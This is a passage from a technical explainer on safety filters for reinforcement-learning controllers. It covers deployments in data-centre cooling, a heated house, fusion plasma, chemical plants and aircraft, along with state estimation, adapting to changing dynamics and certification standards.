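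A common remedy is to penalise corrections, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. With α = 1, a proposal of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.04 and one of 0.2 incurs 0.01, which pushes the learner towards the safe range. Under a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't change the best achievable reward, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe input directly. But during training, random exploration near the edge of the safe range triggers the penalty, so a large α can make the policy too cautious. This may be why the quadrotor's return fell from 214 at α = 1 to 202 at α = 100. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with suitable remedies, a filter inside the policy can match or outperform one in the environment.

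### Choosing the replacement action

The theorem for perfect filters holds for any choice of safe replacement action, because an optimal policy can propose the right action itself. If a policy still proposes unsafe actions, the choice of replacement affects the reward. The nearest safe action isn't always the best one, since a small change to one input may reduce the reward more than a large change to another.

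Suppose that a machine has two inputs, and that changing them by a and b from the preferred action lowers the expected total reward by

½ (9a² + b²)

Safety requires the inputs a and b to satisfy a + b ≥ 1. The nearest safe action changes both inputs by 0.5 and reduces performance by 1.25. Changing a by 0.1 and b by 0.9 reduces performance by only 0.45, although the resulting action is further from the original.

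Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, use this idea to choose the correction. Their filter solves

minimise (u − û)ᵀ W(x) (u − û) subject to u being safe

where W(x) is the curvature of Q at the preferred action, with its sign reversed. In the example, W has the entries 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the filter avoids changing the first input. The safety constraint stays the same, and so does its guarantee. The problem also remains as easy to solve as an ordinary nearest-action correction if the set of safe inputs is convex. With a single input, as in the scalar machine, the weight makes no difference.

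If Q is exactly quadratic in the input, this correction gives the safe action with the highest Q. Otherwise, its Q-value is lower than that of the best safe action by at most

L₂D³ / (3μ³)

where L₂ limits how quickly the curvature changes, μ² is the smallest curvature and D limits the weighted size of the correction. Halving D makes the bound eight times smaller, so the guarantee is most useful for small corrections. Lin and Xu also give a condition under which their correction is at least as good as the nearest safe action. It holds when Q is strongly curved, its curvature changes slowly and the weighted correction is large compared with the possible error.

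The method needs an accurate Q, which Lin and Xu learn from recorded data. An error in the estimated curvature adds another term to the bound. Their learning rule assumes that the controller can choose any input at the next step, including inputs the filter would block. The action with the highest Q may therefore not be the best one for a machine that will need more corrections later.

In a simulated flight around obstacles, the curvature-guided filter and the nearest-action filter both kept a quadrotor safe. With the curvature-guided filter, the quadrotor followed its planned path more closely near the obstacles, and the two filters took about the same time to compute. This is promising for filters added after training, but the test covered only one task and didn't include a policy trained with its filter.

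## Do the guarantees hold outside the laboratory?

Learned controllers have cooled data centres, heated a house, run part of a chemical plant, adjusted fusion plasmas and flown a fighter aircraft. These deployments depended little on the proofs described in earlier sections. Engineers mostly kept the equipment safe by limiting what the learner could change, keeping a conventional controller on standby and letting people intervene.

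*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials, published in 2022, in which a learner controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings by choosing twelve set points and switching equipment on and off. In such a system, software can guarantee limits on the learner's own outputs by blocking any that fall outside them, but a limit on a future sensor reading, such as a room temperature, holds only if a prediction is right.

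### Data-centre cooling

From 2016, operators at Google's data centres manually applied cooling recommendations from an AI system. By 2018 the system controlled cooling directly in several of them. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how much energy different actions would use. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* explains that the software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the existing on-site rules would take over.

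Within months the system was saving about 30% on average, even though the engineers had deliberately restricted it to a narrow operating range. It predicts the results of actions and chooses the best one, which resembles MPC more than model-free learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer deployment that clearly used reinforcement learning, to control the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policies were trained without a simulator, on 15 to 20 months of records from the existing PID controllers. Training rewarded the policies for a high estimated value, and also for staying close to the recorded actions, because value estimates are unreliable for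 actions that are not in the data.

The temperature limit was a soft constraint. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the reward fell in proportion to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C and 25 °C is the limit. This penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it, so the policy has a reason to keep some distance.

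The operator let the policy control four cooling units in each room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven, while PID ran the rest. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption, and no temperature exceeded its limit. The policy controlled all the units for only a day in one room, saving 21%, and for just over two days in the other, saving 20%. These percentages cover only the units in the server rooms. In one room, the saving was about 5 kW, while the servers drew over 550 kW.

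The record of 2,000 hours without a violation is encouraging but short. If every hour carried the same independent risk, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 violations a year, at 95% confidence. Temperatures stayed well below the limit, which is further evidence of safety. In a small test room with a stricter limit of 22 °C, Zhan and colleagues' policy again had no violations, while two other learning methods saved energy by letting the room get too warm.

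Correcting a policy's unsafe actions may be safer than penalising them in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions. The method caused far fewer temperature violations than reward penalties did and still saved substantial power. Giving the learner a narrower task can also reduce risk. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) proposes optimising airflow while keeping the permitted temperature and humidity ranges fixed.

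Commercial claims are harder to assess. FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its software had directly controlled cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months, staying within operator-set limits and meeting service requirements. The announced energy saving of 0.4 MWh a day was modelled, and the "AI" software may not use reinforcement learning. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not indicate what other sites can achieve.

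### An occupied house

The most informative comparison of reinforcement learning with MPC took place in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each controller for about a month. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead and changed only the thermostat's set point, once an hour. The manufacturer's controller still ran the heat pump.

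The learner was also a form of MPC. It started by imitating the house's previous controller, then used each day's data to adjust its model of heat flow and the weights in its cost function. The ordinary MPC used a fixed model that an engineer had fitted. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No added control | MPC | Model-based learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
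| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The learner saved slightly more than MPC on the first measure, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the two methods. The second measure excludes savings from keeping the house colder. MPC did slightly better on this measure, but again the difference was not significant. More than half of the learner's apparent saving therefore seems to come from keeping the house cooler. The comparison is also imperfect because MPC ran in early 2023 and the learner in early 2025.

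The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learner. The first report came on the second day, after the house had become cold, and the learner quickly gave comfort more weight. A fixed rule prevented both controllers from choosing a set point below 17 °C. The rule does not guarantee the room temperature, which can still fall below 17 °C if the heat pump fails or cannot keep up.

The learner's main advantage was that it needed less engineering time. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take six days, compared with nine for MPC. They add that even one day of an engineer's time could cost as much as several years of energy savings, so neither method is yet cheap enough for ordinary homes.

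### Fusion plasma and chemical plants

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies on DIII-D, a US fusion facility. An experiment there, called a shot, typically lasts four or five seconds. The policies could change the heating and gas supply to make the plasma's rotation or electron temperature follow a target.

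The team learned 25 models of the plasma from about 16,000 earlier shots, then trained the policies in these models with PPO. They considered learning on the tokamak itself too risky and expensive. They also tried MPC in simulation, but the settings that worked well needed too much computation to run in real time.

The real test was two shots, with the policy in control for 2.5 seconds of each. The typical error was about 20% of the average target for rotation and 52% for electron temperature. The plasma was nearly always too hot, and its temperature had already been rising sharply when the policy took over. Sonker and colleagues present the shots as demonstrations, since they had no comparison run. The policy's reward penalised tracking errors and changes in plasma pressure but set no hard safety limits. An operator also has little time to judge and correct a policy in 2.5 seconds, so most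 protection has to be automatic or in place beforehand.

Other groups use learning to control the magnetic coils that hold the plasma in place, a task in which instabilities can grow within milliseconds. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy that trains in a simulator and computes its actions directly from magnetic measurements. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of this approach on DIII-D.

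The Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run part of a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the task. The companies developed the policy in a plant simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the plant's control system. The plant's owner adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after almost a year of use, and reported that it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

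Researchers working on chemical processes often keep a conventional controller between the learner and the plant. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe a design in which the learner chooses an economical production schedule and an MPC carries it out within the plant's limits. They consider limits on expected cost insufficient for most engineering systems.

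### A monitor in the cockpit

The clearest example of a run-time monitor in regular service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continually predicts whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. Just before it would be too late for this manoeuvre to work, the system flies it and then returns control to the pilot. Model predictive shielding works in the same way. The F-16 system supervises a human pilot, but its design does not depend on how the pilot chooses actions, so the same design can supervise a learned policy.

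Machine-learning agents have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency reported in 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but did not need to during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence of the agents' ability, but weaker evidence that the agents could fly safely without safety pilots on board.

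### When the state is only an estimate

The filters in earlier sections used the machine's exact state, but a real filter has only sensor readings. Suppose the scalar machine, x′ = 1.2x + u, is at the edge of its safe set, x = 2.5, but its sensor reads 2.4. A filter that treats this reading as exact allows any input up to −0.38. An input of −0.38 would move the machine to 2.62, and its motor is too weak to bring it back.

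If the designer knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1, the filter can act as if the machine were in the highest state consistent with the reading. At a reading of 2.4, it requires full braking, which keeps the machine in the set. This margin also makes the filter more cautious at other readings. At a reading of 2.0, it changes a proposed input of +0.3 to −0.02, whereas with an exact sensor it would have allowed +0.1.

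This approach needs a reliable bound on the error, which may not exist. In one DIII-D shot, the measured rotation spiked soon after the policy took over. Sonker and colleagues largely attribute the spike to errors in the measuring equipment. The policy reduced the heating, as it had been trained to do, and the rotation fell too far.

Live measurements can also differ systematically from the training data. Physicists reconstruct smooth plasma measurements after a shot, while the control system must use faster, noisier estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained a network on about 5,000 shots to turn the smooth measurements into imitation live ones, including their uncertainty. During training, they gave the policy the imitation measurements and used the smooth ones for the plasma model and the critic.

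In simulation, the rotation policy scored −299 when trained and tested on smooth measurements. A policy trained on smooth measurements scored −1,032 when tested on imitations of live measurements, and training on the imitations raised the score to −405. The same network produced the imitations for both training and testing, so this result does not show how closely they match measurements from the real instruments.

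Some important quantities, such as the temperature deep inside a wall, have no sensor. The sensor readings then don't capture the full state, so two situations with identical readings may develop differently. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ways to estimate the hidden part of the state. A Kalman filter repeatedly predicts the state with a model and corrects the prediction with the latest reading, Bayesian methods keep a probability for each possible state, and recurrent neural networks learn a memory of past readings.

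Sonker and colleagues gave the policy the memory from their plasma models, which raised the simulated rotation score from −383 to −299. A policy that received only the present readings and the time since the shot began scored −316. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from information about the shot's phase. In a second simulator, however, adding the time made the policy worse, while the memory still helped.

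Schoellig and colleagues note that many learning-based methods assume access to the full state, and that learning from partial measurements is particularly challenging. A memory can improve performance without giving an error bound usable in a proof.

### When the machine changes

A certificate covers only a certain range of dynamics, and a system's dynamics change as motors wear, filters clog and catalysts decay. If the scalar machine's factor starts at 1.2 and rises by 0.01 a month, a certificate for factors up to 1.25 is valid for five months. After that, the safety filter may keep running normally even though its guarantee no longer holds.

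An engineer can retrain the policy on recent data before this happens. Zhan and colleagues designed their data-centre system so that engineers could collect new records every few months and retrain or fine-tune the policy. Each new policy needs new safety tests.

The learner in the Indiana house adapted every night, and its errors show why automatic adaptation needs supervision. It learned a negative value for the area through which sunlight heats the house, which would mean that sunshine cools it. The controller never experimented, so the data varied too little to identify such quantities well. The thermostat also measured temperature in a different place from the learner's sensor and sometimes turned the heating off earlier than the learner predicted. The model's simple physical structure limited the effect of these problems, and the controller still saved energy.

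Communication failures can also corrupt what an adaptive controller learns. If a command to turn up the heating never arrives but the software records it as delivered, the controller learns that heating has little effect. That error may affect its later decisions, whereas a fixed MPC would lose only the one command. Faults in communication or measurement interrupted the house trial five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the thermostat's setting back after every command and excluding data from commands that did not take effect.

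Another option is to let the learner update only the model inside a conventional controller. Bloor and colleagues describe a method that adjusts an MPC's model as a catalyst loses activity. The MPC can keep applying the plant's limits, but an error in the updated model can cause the plant to exceed them.

Safe continual learning aims to let the policy adapt throughout a machine's life without breaking the machine's safety limits. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys these methods and groups them by how they maintain safety as conditions change. Most of the difficulty arises between a change and the learner's response. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) argues that even temporary violations during this period are unacceptable for physical machines, and introduces three test environments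 to measure them.

Continual learners often replay old data to avoid forgetting earlier tasks. This data can be misleading after a machine is damaged, because actions that were safe before the damage may no longer be safe. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) simulates sudden damage by removing joints from walking robots, and calls the combination of safe and continual learning understudied. For now, the more cautious approach is to keep a tested policy unchanged during operation, monitor whether its model still predicts the machine's behaviour, and switch to a fallback when it does not.

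### When other agents react

A proof usually treats the surroundings as a fixed random process or a bounded disturbance. But other drivers, robots and controllers respond to what the machine does, and may change their behaviour over time. The server rooms had a mild form of this problem, because while the policy controlled four cooling units, the PID controllers on the remaining units responded to the same air. Some of those reactions disappeared as the policy took over more units, so results with four units could not fully predict results with all of them. Zhan and colleagues expanded the policy's control in stages, which let them check each step.

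Assuming the worst about other agents restores a guarantee but can prevent a machine from doing its job. A car travelling at 30 m/s that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop. If the car in front is travelling at the same speed and can brake no harder, a gap of 30 metres is enough. A gap of 105 metres would also protect against the car in front stopping instantly, but would be impractical in heavy traffic.

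The shorter gap is safe only if the assumption about the other car is true. IEEE 2846, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, therefore calls for developers to state which behaviours of other road users their safety models treat as reasonably foreseeable. Others can then criticise and test the assumption, but drivers may still behave differently.

Power grids have the same problem on a larger scale, because many controllers share one network. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) reviews coordinated learning and run-time monitors for this setting. The open problems include scaling the methods to large grids, fitting them into existing infrastructure and handling uncertainty.

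### When a limit is hard to write down

For many limits, nobody can write down the function g(x, u) from which a safe set is calculated. The last two discomfort reports from the Indiana house came even though the controller had met its numerical target. The set point and the measured temperature were both 18 °C, which matched the occupants' stated preference at the time. The estimates of dissatisfaction in the table also depend on assumed clothing and activity, which no sensor measured.

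For a household robot, whether a movement is safe can depend on what the objects are. A robot arm may carry a cup of water over an empty table but not over a laptop, even if both paths avoid every collision. In 2024 Lukas Brunke and colleagues presented a filter that uses a camera and a language model to handle such cases. It works in four steps:

1. The robot builds a three-dimensional map and labels the objects in it.
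2. A language model judges which combinations are dangerous, such as holding water above electronics.
3. The software turns each judgement into a limit, for example a forbidden region above the laptop or a maximum tilt for the cup.
4. A control barrier function corrects any command that would break one of these limits.

Also in 2024, Leonardo Santos and colleagues let a person add limits in ordinary language while a robot was moving. A vision-language model finds the area the person describes, and a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation updates the safe set to exclude it.

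Both methods extend safety filters to limits that an engineer could not list in advance. The mathematical guarantee applies only once a limit is expressed as a region or a bound. If the camera misses the laptop, or the language model does not identify the water as a hazard, the barrier function enforces the other limits but not the missing one. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping fixed collision and speed limits and allowing the language model only to add restrictions.

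### What rules and standards require

Certification rules mostly treat learned controllers as the deployments above do, by limiting their authority and requiring a simpler system to monitor them. ASTM International's standard F3269 applies this idea to aircraft functions that are too complex to verify fully. A monitor checks the complex function's behaviour and switches to a recovery function if the aircraft approaches a safety limit. The developer must show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are reliable enough for the aircraft's level of risk, but can treat the complex function as untrusted.

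The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It covers models trained in advance and frozen before approval, and excludes models that keep learning in service. The developer has to define the conditions in which the system may operate, justify the training data and show that the model performs as intended within those conditions.

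The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 with most of its rules due to apply from January 2027, includes requirements for machines whose behaviour evolves. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. It must be possible to record data about safety-related decisions, and to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. An independent body must also assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

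Freezing a policy makes its approval meaningful but leaves it unable to adapt as the machine wears. A separately approved monitor eases this conflict, but it also contains a model of the machine, so engineers have to check that model against the worn machine.
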